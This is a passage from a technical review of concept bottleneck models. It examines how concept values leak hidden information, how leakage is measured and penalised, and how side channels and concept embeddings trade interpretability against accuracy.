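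task loss + α · average of [g · log(g/h) + (1 − g) · log((1 − g)/(1 − h))],

where g is the readable model's estimate of the risk, h is the network's, and α does the same job as λ. If g is 0.6, the bracket is about 0.02 when h is 0.7 and 0.31 when h is 0.9, so small disagreements cost little and large ones a lot.

The network without a penalty was right for 84 of the 122 test patients (68.9%), the two-feature model for 85 (69.7%), and the best network with a penalty for 88 (72.1%). A difference of three or four patients could easily be chance. Rachidi and colleagues tried eight values of α with each of two penalties, so the best result on the test set probably overstates the method's accuracy. Their results support the claim that the penalty did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but not the claim that it improved accuracy.

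Their other penalty pulled each prediction towards the average outcome for patients at the same stage of the disease, and reduced accuracy for most values of α. This is probably because 595 of the 812 patients were at stage 2, where about 55% died within five years, so the penalty pulled nearly three quarters of the predictions towards the same number.

Rachidi and colleagues' evidence of interpretability was an estimate of how much each feature contributed to the predictions. With the first penalty, age and LDH rose from second and third place to first and second. The penalty therefore worked as intended, but it did not make the network's internal variables more legible. When the network disagrees with the two-feature model, neither the penalty nor the ranking explains why. A hospital that needs a readable prediction could use the two-feature model, which did about as well.

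### Naming concepts before or after training

Sparse training produces parts that people can describe and test, though so far only in small models and for a minority of the parts. It can reveal variables that hardly anyone would put on a concept list. One such variable in a Python model, "average number of opening brackets so far", helped researchers find a mistake that ordinary models also make. The circuits in a weight-sparse model run from the input to the answer, whereas a concept bottleneck makes only one layer readable and leaves the network that computes the concepts as opaque as before.

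Labels let people choose what the network represents. A radiologist who wants to correct "bone spur" needs a variable for bone spurs, and a concept loss can train one. A sparse network might split bone spurs across several neurons by the position of the spur, or have no neuron that matches the radiologist's term. Labels also let people measure how often a concept value is wrong. When a sparse neuron responds to something outside its description, it is unclear whether the network or the description is wrong.

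The two approaches also require human work at different stages. Labelling happens before training and grows with the number of concepts and examples, while naming happens afterwards and grows with the size of the model. A model can combine the approaches, as Madsen and colleagues' language model does by using both labelled and unlabelled concepts.

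## Can a network predict the concepts correctly and still hide other information in them?

Suppose a concept bottleneck has to distinguish two equally common species that both have striped wings, and "striped wing" is its only concept. If the final predictor received the true concept values, its input would be 1 for every bird and its accuracy would be 50%. But this network passes on probabilities, which are 0.95 for every bird of the first species and 0.75 for every bird of the second. Both values mean "probably striped", so the concept accuracy is 100%. Because the values also reveal the species, which is called leakage, the final predictor can identify every bird correctly with a threshold of 0.85.

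Joint training can reward this leakage. The concept loss for a striped bird is the negative natural logarithm of the network's output, which is 0.051 for an output of 0.95 and 0.288 for 0.75. A network that outputs 0.95 for both species has an average concept loss of 0.051. The leaking network, which outputs 0.95 for one species and 0.75 for the other, has an average of 0.169, or 0.118 more. But its task loss can fall from 0.693, the loss from giving each species a probability of 0.5, to almost zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss whenever 0.118λ is less than 0.693, or λ is below about 5.9.

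A larger λ prevents this leak but not smaller ones. For example, outputs of 0.95 and 0.94 also separate the two species perfectly. They raise the average concept loss by only 0.005 nats, so using them would reduce the total loss at any λ below about 130. The final predictor needs much larger weights to use such a small gap, but the objective doesn't limit their size.

Leakage also undermines corrections. If a person confirms that a wing is striped by setting the value to 1, the two species become indistinguishable, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50% even though the person's input was correct.

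### Leakage that nothing in training rewards

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew attention to the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* According to the summary of their findings in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), joint and sequential training tended to put extra information about the image into the concept values, and independent training came closest to working as a bottleneck should. Under all three schemes, the concept values often depended on parts of the image that had no meaningful connection to the concept.

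The task loss is not the only cause of leakage, which also occurs in sequential training, where the concept predictor finishes training before the task is introduced. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A predictor given those true values could only guess, but the sequential bottleneck was right 69% of the time.

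This happens because a concept probability depends on how closely an image resembles the concept. A nine, for instance, may look slightly more like a four than a zero does. These small differences preserve information about the digit's overall shape. The "four" value was strongly correlated (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images varied, and a classifier that used only this direction distinguished odd from even digits 86% of the time. The concept predictor was not trained to pass this information on, but the final predictor could still use it.

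Mahinpei and colleagues found much more leakage when they combined joint training with an incomplete list of concepts. They generated data from three numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two of them were positive. The concepts were "first number positive" and "second number positive", with none for the third. The true values of these two concepts allow a score of at most 0.875, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the bottleneck scored 0.999. Each of its two concept values predicted the sign of the third number with a score of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent.

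Adding the third concept did not remove all the leakage. Each concept value still predicted the other two with scores above 0.6. The final predictor's weights also made the first concept look more important than it was in the true rule, so they would have misled anyone who read them as an explanation. Concept whitening did not solve the problem either. In another experiment with digits, the whitened axes were uncorrelated, but each still revealed all three of the concepts "is a one", "is a two" and "is a three".

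### Measuring what leaks

Concept accuracy can't reveal leakage, so researchers have proposed measures that compare the predicted concept values with the true ones. Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In concepts-task leakage, a predicted concept value reveals more about the answer than the true value does:

I(ĉ_i; y) > I(c_i; y),

where I is mutual information, c_i is the true value of concept i, ĉ_i is the predicted value and y is the answer. In the example with the two striped species, the true value reveals nothing about the species and the predicted value reveals 0.69 nats, which is everything there is to know. In interconcept leakage, a predicted value reveals more about another concept than the true value does, as when "striped wing" also indicates the length of the bill.

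They illustrate both kinds with artificial data in which the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. In a binarised bottleneck, the predicted values for the first concept formed two groups, one for "present" and one for "absent". In a joint model with λ = 1, the values within each group also varied with the second concept and with the answer. At λ = 0.01, the values followed the answer more closely than they followed the concept. The concept list was complete in this experiment, so a weak concept loss was enough to let in other information even when the network had no missing concept to make up for. This extra information may also be why corrections slightly increased the error of Koh and colleagues' knee model with λ = 0.01.

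Parisini and colleagues attribute leakage to weak concept losses, incomplete concept lists, final predictors of the wrong form, and concept representations that can hold too much information. They report that their two leakage scores are better than earlier ones at predicting how well a model responds to corrections.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a single quantity for the whole list:

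I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. If the first has an average loss of 0.69 and the second a loss of 0.10, the predicted values leak about 0.59 nats. This measure ignores some of what Parisini and colleagues count. If "striped wing" reveals the bill length and bill length is also on the list, the first classifier already has that information.

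They tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information the simulated predictions contained. The estimates generally fell as the leak shrank, as they should. But the estimates also depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. A classifier too weak to find the leaked information would also underestimate the leak. They call for tests on real datasets, where the true amount of leakage is unknown.

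Parisini and colleagues say that an independently trained bottleneck that passes on only zeros and ones cannot leak, but Makonnen and colleagues cite evidence that it leaks a little. Rounding turns both 0.95 and 0.75 into 1, so a binarised value can reveal extra information only when it is wrong. If the network regularly mistakes one species' stripes for plain wings, that mistake helps to identify the species. This kind of leakage shows up as lower concept accuracy, but with over a hundred concepts and a few errors per photograph, the pattern of errors could still reveal a good deal.

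### A benchmark with known concepts

Leakage is hard to study on real data because nobody knows whether the concept list is complete or the labels are right. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020, and 72 of them used the CUB bird dataset, which has the labelling problems that Saralajew and colleagues described. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built artificial datasets where they set the rule connecting concepts to answers.

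In one of these, a model classifies pictures of cartoon robots into two types. The robots vary in nine body features, such as head shape, and a known rule determines the type from some of them. The researchers trained bottlenecks with five concept lists. The first contained exactly the concepts in the rule. The second contained the concepts a person would list after seeing a limited sample of robots, and left out some kinds of foot. The third used the second list with labels from a machine, a language model wrote the fourth, and an image-and-text model picked single words for the fifth. For these last three, the researchers used a type of bottleneck designed to work without human labels.

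They then replaced the model's uncertain concept values with the true labels. The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs. An ordinary network without concepts was right 88% of the time.

| Concept list | No corrections | Up to one correction | All uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Listed by a person from a sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
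| Same list, labelled by a machine | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Single words | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% |

When the bottleneck used the right concepts, correcting a single value made it more accurate than the ordinary network. But giving it true values for the concepts in the automated lists lowered its accuracy, in one case to little better than chance.

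To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own predictions, rounding every uncertain concept value to 0 or 1, so that a 0.75 became a 1. Rounding didn't change which concepts each model predicted to be present, but on the automated lists accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the true labels. The models must have been relying on the exact probabilities. The researchers attribute this to leakage, and accuracy fell in the same way on two real datasets.

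Rounding is an easy test to run on a finished bottleneck, but it probably overstates leakage. A value of 0.6 for a half-hidden wing reflects reasonable doubt, and rounding removes that doubt along with any hidden information. Comparing the lists is therefore more informative than the fall alone. True labels helped every type of model more than its own rounded predictions did with the first two lists, but generally not with the automated lists.

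Corrections can also help less than expected for reasons unrelated to leakage. On the first two lists, the researchers compared a simulated expert with a language model. Both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's answers gave the bottleneck 42% of the improvement that perfect answers would have given, while the language model's gave it only 11%. The language model could not tell whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

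### Penalising the extra information

A concept loss penalises a value for revealing too little about its concept. Almudévar and colleagues add a second penalty for revealing too much. In the notation used so far, they minimise

L_task + λ · L_concept + γ · Σ_j KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j)),

where z_j is the internal value for concept j. The distribution p(z_j | x) describes the values the network produces for the image x, and q(z_j | c_j) describes the values it should produce if it knew only the true label. For a yes-or-no concept, q is centred on 3 when the concept is present and on −3 when it is absent. The penalty then amounts to a squared distance, so it pulls the values for all striped birds towards 3, whatever their species.

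The network also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. Without the noise, a final predictor could use a gap as small as the one between 0.95 and 0.94, but with the noise, such a small gap reveals little about the species. The penalty is always at least as large as the amount of leaked information in nats, and leaked information can lower the task loss by at most that amount. In principle, then, leaks of any size can't reduce the total loss once γ reaches 1, whereas no value of λ has this effect.

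Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty on tasks where they had deliberately left some properties off the concept list. Their leakage score is the share of uncertainty about these unlisted properties that the internal values remove, beyond what the true concepts explain.

| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
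| Unconstrained network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| With weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| With medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| With strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

MPI3D is a set of pictures that differ in a few known properties. The task was to name an object's shape from concepts that contain almost no information about shape. All the concept models recognised every concept with 100% accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck also named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, while a binarised bottleneck did so only 24.2% of the time. About three quarters of the ordinary bottleneck's answers were therefore right only because of hidden information, and neither of its accuracy figures showed this.

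The strong penalty removed this information and lowered accuracy to about the level of the binarised bottleneck. Almudévar and colleagues say that such a drop shouldn't count against the method, because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. This describes the model accurately, but a user who needs to know the shape has still lost most of the correct answers.

On the other two datasets, the penalty had less effect on both leakage and accuracy. On CUB, the medium penalty reduced leakage from 3.8% to 2.8% with almost no loss of accuracy, and the strong one reduced it to 2.4% but lowered accuracy by four points. These leakage figures vary by about one point between runs, so the reductions are uncertain. On CIFAR-10, leakage hardly changed at any strength. The researchers acknowledge that removing leakage completely is difficult for varied images. Part of the reason may be that the networks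 recognised only about 85% of the CIFAR-10 concepts correctly. A network that fails to recognise a concept in some images can't give all the images with that concept the same value.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. On a fourth dataset, Shapes3D, the weak penalty reduced the score from 18.1% to 2.5%, but the model still named the object's shape with 100% accuracy, compared with 29.7% for the binarised bottleneck. The score covered the colours of the floor and wall but not the shape, so it missed the shape information that the network was still passing on. Comparing the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts alone exposes this leak.

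Some of the hidden information had no effect on the answer. In Shapes3D, the ordinary bottleneck's values removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. The penalty reduced this to zero at every strength. The measure from Makonnen and colleagues would miss such information because it counts only what helps to predict the answer. The information could still matter to someone who wants a value to represent only the concept it is labeled with, or who wants to keep a patient's sex out of a diagnosis.

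The penalty also made corrections more reliable. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the ordinary bottleneck's error, while the models with weak and medium penalties responded best to corrections. On the AwA2 animals, where every model leaked little, corrections worked about equally well for all models.

### A penalty that raises accuracy

Galliamov and colleagues report a more attractive result, in which a penalty on information reduces leakage and usually improves accuracy as well. Their objective can be written as

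L_task + L_concept + β · I(x; ĉ),

where I(x; ĉ) is the information that the predicted concepts carry about the image. They use two approximations of this objective, since nobody can compute the last term exactly.

Unlike the term that Almudévar and colleagues use, this one counts everything the concept values reveal, including what they are supposed to reveal. The concept loss discourages the network from removing the intended information, but the task loss also discourages it from removing hidden information that helps with the answer. In the example with the two striped species, the leak lowers the task loss by 0.69 and raises the concept loss by 0.12. At β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the penalty adds at most 0.35, so leaking still lowers the total loss by at least 0.22. The penalty should therefore work best against information that is useless for the task, and removing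 such information need not reduce accuracy.

The results are consistent with this. For jointly trained bottlenecks that pass on probabilities, accuracy on CUB rose from 70.8% to 72.7% and 72.6% with the two versions of the penalty. On aPY, a set of pictures of everyday objects and animals, it rose from 79.7% to 85.0% and 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network without concepts. On AwA2 accuracy changed little, and several types of bottleneck became slightly less accurate, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. The CUB baseline was also weak. Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck had reached 80.1% six years earlier, and the unconstrained network in the new experiments reached 91.9%.

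To measure leakage, Galliamov and colleagues used a score for how much each predicted concept reveals beyond what its true label would. On CUB, the penalty lowered the score from 4.69 to about 2.0. When they removed the half of the concepts most useful for naming the species, the score rose to 16.3 without the penalty and about 13.2 with it. Removing these concepts raised the score much more than the penalty lowered it. Parisini and colleagues consider this score, among others, a poor predictor of how a model responds to corrections.

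The evidence on corrections is mixed. Averaged over a series of corrections, accuracy on CUB was 54% for the ordinary bottleneck and about 65% for the penalised ones. On AwA2 it was 85% and about 92%. The researchers report that accuracy rose steadily as they corrected more concepts. But the CUB average of 65% is lower than the 73% that the penalised models reached with no corrections, which is hard to reconcile with a steady rise.

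It is also unclear why the penalty helps. Galliamov and colleagues expected the penalised models to carry less information about the image, but the ordinary bottlenecks sometimes carried less. They suggest that ordinary training discards useful information along with the rest, while training with the penalty is more selective. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it, and results for six values of β were inconclusive. In general, training a network to improve a measurement of its internals can change the measurement without changing the property it was meant to track.

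### Is some leakage worth keeping?

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage on the grounds that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. People can't afford to label every relevant property, and they often don't know in advance which ones will matter. A model that uses only the listed concepts can't be more accurate than those concepts allow, and he doubts that users will accept a large loss of accuracy for a cleaner explanation. The remaining option is to let the model use other information in a controlled way.

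He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part that a correction changes and a remainder, R, that it leaves alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c),

which means that the remainders contain everything in the image that helps with the answer and is missing from the concepts. The second, localisation, requires that the information the concept itself contributes to the answer be in the part that a correction changes. A radiologist could then correct "bone spur" without erasing whatever else the model had noticed in the X-ray.

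The leak in the striped-wing example is not benign by this definition, because a single number encodes both the stripes and the species, so overwriting one also erases the other. The definition of benign leakage therefore excludes the kind most critics have in mind.

The strongest result in the paper doesn't test that kind of leakage either. The bird classifier that beat a strict bottleneck by nearly 26 points had 500 free units in addition to its 22 concept units. Most researchers would call the free units a side channel, so the result is weak evidence on whether the values of the concept units themselves should contain hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that the intervention loss also made some bottlenecks without free units respond to corrections.

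He also argues that the claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable can't be tested, because critics rarely define interpretability. On the usual measures, such as concept accuracy and the response to corrections, his leaky network did as well as the strict one or better. This is a fair criticism of those measures, but the claim becomes testable if we count a concept as legible only when its effect on the output matches its description. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to how the tumour looks.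 One could detect this by comparing the correction's actual effect with the effect expected from the concept's description.

The robot benchmark can test the defence on an incomplete concept list. Whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat helps determine its type. Feet come in ten varieties, but the training pictures showed only six. The second concept list had a separate concept for each of those six and none for "pointy" in general, so the correct value of every foot concept was "no" for the 40% of test robots with unfamiliar feet. With all uncertain concepts corrected, the ordinary bottleneck correctly classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

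Skirzyński and colleagues also trained three models that let more information through. The best of them represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. Before corrections, it was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary bottleneck, so the extra information helped, consistent with the defence. But after corrections its lead shrank to about two points, and none of the three models beat the ordinary network's 88%.

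The model's concept representations still contained the information. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell from these representations whether the feet were pointy or flat 99% of the time. Probes trained on robots with familiar feet scored only between 30% and 90% on the unfamiliar ones. The network had encoded the shape of the new feet in a form that a predictor trained on the old ones couldn't use. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections less reliable when inputs differ from the training data, but he leaves aside the related danger of misleading shortcuts, which he considers a problem for neural networks in general. That danger is a central objection for someone who chose a bottleneck to guard against such failures.

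Leakage is much less necessary when the list of concepts is complete. The second task in the benchmark is to check whether a completed sudoku board is valid, and its 27 concepts, the rules for each row, column and block, together determine the answer. The researchers let each model abstain on boards where its confidence was low, provided it was right on 99% of the rest. The bottleneck answered 80% of the boards, and the ordinary network answered 3%. The comparison favours the bottleneck, which received 27 additional labels for every training board, but it did not need hidden information. Its difficulty was in recognising the concepts from the images. When the researchers made the images harder to read, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few points, but the share of boards with at least one mistaken concept rose from a quarter to more than half, and the bottleneck answered only 59%.

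Leakage can also help people improve an incomplete list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing a model that uses concept probabilities with one that uses only yes-or-no values. If the model with probabilities is much more accurate, the list probably lacks something the task needs, and an expert can look for it. Penalising leakage from the start may hide this warning, so it makes sense to measure leakage before removing it.

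Almudévar and colleagues, who criticise leakage, propose adding an unlabelled variable for whatever the task needs beyond the concepts, so that the named values can encode only their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends leakage, also wants to keep the additional information separate from the part of the representation that a person corrects. However, adding a separate variable is not enough to prevent leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their three-number model a free unit for the missing concept, the unit did not learn that concept reliably, and the named units continued to leak.

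## What is gained and lost when information may bypass the concepts?

A strict bottleneck lets information reach the answer only through the concept values. A side channel adds a second path, in which the network computes unlabelled numbers from the image and passes them to the final predictor along with the concept values. Madsen and colleagues' language model also has such a path.

Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side channel as a direct form of leakage. Correcting the concepts leaves the side channel unchanged, and the final predictor may rely on it so heavily that the correction has little effect.

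### Zeros and ones, with a separate path for the rest

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez started from a binarised bottleneck in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). Their network draws 200 random sets of zeros and ones from its concept probabilities, makes a prediction from each set and averages the results. The final predictor learns only from true concept labels, so it cannot learn what the difference between a concept probability of 0.95 and one of 0.75 reveals about the species.

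They give two reasons why such a bottleneck is less accurate than one that passes on probabilities. The concept list may be incomplete, and the network predicts each concept separately. Suppose a dark wing is either black or brown, and the network gives each colour a probability of 0.5. If it draws each value separately, a quarter of the draws contain both colours and another quarter neither, so half describe no real bird. A predictor that receives the probabilities can learn that a pair of 0.5s means "black or brown".

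Their remedy for separate predictions is an autoregressive concept predictor, which predicts the concepts one after another, using the image and the concepts already drawn:

p(c | x) = Π_k p(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1}).

Once the method has drawn "black", the probability of "brown" falls to almost zero. Corrections affect related concepts in the same way. If a person confirms that the wing is brown, the method gives very little weight to sets in which it had already drawn "black".

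Havasi and colleagues tested this on the CUB birds and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as a patient's vital signs move away from normal. Its 22 concepts included "severe hypotension", which adds 3 to the score. Both concept lists were complete. In the table, a model's concept predictions count as correct only if every one of them is correct.

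| Model | All concepts, hospital | Answer, hospital | All concepts, birds | Answer, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, probabilities, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Binarised | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Binarised, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

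At λ = 0.01, the joint model got all 112 bird concepts right in one photograph out of a thousand but named 82.1% of the birds correctly. The binarised model was 3.2 points less accurate on the birds than the best joint model, and predicting the concepts in sequence recovered 2.2 of those points. On the hospital data, sequential prediction recovered all the lost accuracy.

The bird comparison isn't entirely fair, because the binarised models had a larger final predictor and trained for at least 150 passes through the data, compared with 60 for the others. The autoregressive model's two bird figures are also suspiciously close. Like Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks, the model may largely recognise the species and then fill in that species' concepts.

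To test the side channel, Havasi and colleagues removed concepts from the lists and added unlabelled yes-or-no variables, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for the birds. With the side channel, the binarised models were about as accurate as a joint model that passed on probabilities. Users can also switch the side channel off. A small extra network then predicts the unlabelled values from the concepts alone, so the final predictor receives no other information about the image. With the side channel off, accuracy was the same as for a model built without one.

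On the hospital data, correcting concepts still helped as much as it did in a model trained on the full list. On the bird data, it helped less only when the list was very short. This is probably because the final predictor was trained on true concept values, which encouraged it to rely on them, much as an intervention loss does. The main drawback was the extra compute. Based on the paper's approximate times, training took about 19 times as long as for an ordinary bottleneck on the hospital data, and between five and six times as long on the bird data.

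### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made more room inside the concepts instead. For each concept, their concept embedding model computes two vectors (lists of numbers) from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". It predicts the concept's probability p from the two vectors and passes on the mixture

v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻.

Suppose p is 0.1, v⁺ is (2, 0) and v⁻ is (0, 3). The final predictor receives (0.2, 2.7). If a person marks the concept as present, p becomes 1 and the predictor receives (2, 0). Both vectors can contain other information about the image, so a correction replaces one set of hidden information with another instead of erasing it. During training, the researchers randomly replaced p with the true label a quarter of the time so that the final predictor would learn to respond to corrections.

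The table compares the accuracy of this model with that of four others on three tasks.

| Task | Unconstrained | Binarised bottleneck | Bottleneck with probabilities | Same, with free units | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Birds | 73.4% | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Faces | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

In the first task, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. The concept list is complete, but a linear final layer can't compute this rule from the two concept values. The vectors can encode the answer itself, so the improvement from 51% to 99% doesn't come from making up for missing concepts. The faces, in contrast, belong to 256 classes defined by eight attributes, and the concept list included only six of them.

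Correcting concepts had little effect on the model with free units but clearly helped the concept embedding model. A few wrong corrections also harmed it less than they harmed ordinary bottlenecks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the vector for the wrong state still contains useful information about the answer. This makes the model less sensitive to human error, but it also means the concept's label doesn't fully describe what the vector contributes. With the complete list of bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck generally responded better to correct values.

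As evidence of interpretability, they grouped the images by their vectors for a concept and checked whether images in the same group had the same label for it. On the birds, their model scored 86.1 out of 100, and the bottleneck with probabilities scored 80.8. But the unconstrained network, which hadn't learned any concepts, scored higher than the bottleneck, at 82.1. Because the concept labels were decided by vote for each species, vectors that encode only the species would score well, and the images with the most similar "white wings" vectors did tend to show the same kind of bird.

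Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented the model as overcoming the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Parisini and colleagues reply that it still faces the trade-off and favours accuracy. They show that the model's accuracy comes mainly from the extra information about the answer in the vectors, and that each concept's vector also contains information about other concepts.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured both kinds of leakage in one training run of each design. The concept embedding model leaked roughly twice as much as the ordinary bottleneck, scoring 0.098 against 0.052 for information about the answer and 0.024 against 0.012 for information about other concepts. Another design scored almost zero on both because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that a model uses its concepts.

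### An extra answer during training

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, added a second path that is used only during training. In their cooperative bottleneck, the image network has two outputs, one that predicts the concepts and one that predicts the species directly. The final predictor receives only the concepts, so the direct prediction can affect the final answer only by shaping the features the network uses to compute the concepts.

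They also added a loss that separates the concepts. For each concept, it rewards similar features in pictures that share a label and perpendicular features in pictures that don't:

(1 − d₁) + λ · |d₂|,

where d₁ is the cosine similarity between pictures with the same label and d₂ the similarity between pictures with different labels.

On the birds, the unconstrained network was right 82.3% of the time and the joint bottleneck 80.1%. The extra output raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 83.6%, and adding the separating loss raised it to 84.1%. On a set of cancer images, the full method reached 54.2%, compared with 51.1% for the unconstrained network. With the extra output alone, the model predicted 93.9% of the bird concepts correctly, compared with 96.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. Adding the separating loss raised the model's concept accuracy to 97.3%.

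To check for leakage, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou rounded the trained model's concept values to 0 or 1. Accuracy on the birds fell only from 84.1% to 84.0%, so the final predictor hardly used the exact probabilities. But the pattern of zeros and ones could still encode the species, and training the image network to predict the species may encourage this.

They then tested the models on pictures with altered backgrounds. In training, each species appeared on its own background colour 80% of the time. When that share fell to 30% in the test, accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 27.7% for the unconstrained network, from 83.6% to 32.9% for the joint bottleneck, and from 85.8% to 36.2% for the cooperative model. The concepts helped, but every model still depended heavily on the background.

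On bird pictures damaged by blur, fog, snow and similar effects, the cooperative model averaged 64.9% and the unconstrained network 63.3%. This 1.6-point lead is no larger than on undamaged pictures, which suggests that the cooperative model is a somewhat better classifier but not especially resistant to damage.

### Measuring reliance on the side channel

None of these results shows how often a side channel decides the answer. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a way to measure this that works for many designs. They describe each one as three functions. One predicts the concepts c from the image x, another predicts the side channel z from x, and a third predicts the answer y from c and z:

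p(y | x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z).

In a concept embedding model, z consists of the pairs of vectors. In some other designs, z selects a logical rule that the model applies to the concepts.

Any such model can also run in bottleneck mode, which replaces p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image. The side channel then contains no information about the image, so only the concepts can distinguish one image from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which the model gives the same answer in normal mode and bottleneck mode. If switching to bottleneck mode changes the answer for 150 of 1,000 images, the score is 85%.

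The score is easy to understand, but it is an estimate from a sample. Debot and Marra say that a score of 60% on 1,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%.

Havasi and colleagues had proposed a different measure, the completeness score, which estimates what fraction of the available information about the answer the concepts contain:

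I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

Debot and Marra point out that the completeness score can equal 1 even when the final predictor ignores the concepts. Suppose the concepts contain everything relevant, but the predictor takes its answer from a single side-channel unit that has already computed it. The completeness score is perfect, but if a constant replaces that unit, the model gives every image the same answer, and SIS is low.

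SIS has weaknesses too. If a model answers "no" 90% of the time, it can ignore the concepts and still score about 90%, because bottleneck mode then always answers "no". Debot and Marra therefore require all the outputs for an image to match in their digit task, where most outputs are "no". The score also misses changes in confidence that leave the answer the same, and it doesn't test whether the concept values represent the concepts they are labeled with. To limit leakage, Debot and Marra round those values to 0 or 1 and prevent the task loss from changing the concept predictor.

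### From an architectural choice to a dial

The same comparison can serve as a penalty during training. Debot and Marra's objective is equivalent to minimising

L_task + α · L_concept + β · D(normal prediction, bottleneck prediction),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. At β = 0, the network may use the side channel freely. If β is large enough, using it never pays, and the model behaves like a strict bottleneck.

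A made-up example shows what happens in between. Suppose the concepts always leave two species equally likely, and a side channel can help choose between them. The side channel points to the right species 60% of the time in a third of the photographs, 80% in another third, and 100% in the rest. Let D be the total variation distance, one of the measures Debot and Marra suggest. With two species, D is the difference between the probabilities that the two modes give to either species.

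If the side channel is right with frequency r, and the network gives its choice a probability of q, the average cost is

−r · ln q − (1 − r) · ln(1 − q) + β · (q − ½).

Raising q slightly above ½ lowers this loss only if β is below 4r − 2. The network therefore stops using the side channel at β = 0.4 when r is 60%, at 1.2 when it is 80%, and at 2 when it is 100%. The following results assume that bottleneck mode breaks ties by always naming the same species.

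| β | Accuracy | SIS |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | 77% | 67% |
| 1.2 to 2 | 67% | 83% |
| Above 2 | 50% | 100% |

The first increase in SIS lowers accuracy by 3 points and the last lowers it by 17, because the network discards the least useful information first. A designer limited to either a strict bottleneck or an unrestricted side channel can choose only the first or last row.

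Debot and Marra tested the penalty on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The models had to predict three of the dataset's labels (male, young and attractive), using its other facial attributes as concepts. These concepts do not fully determine the three labels. For each design, the researchers tried all 39 combinations of 13 β values from 0 to 5 and three network sizes. They then plotted accuracy against SIS for the versions that no other version beat on both measures.

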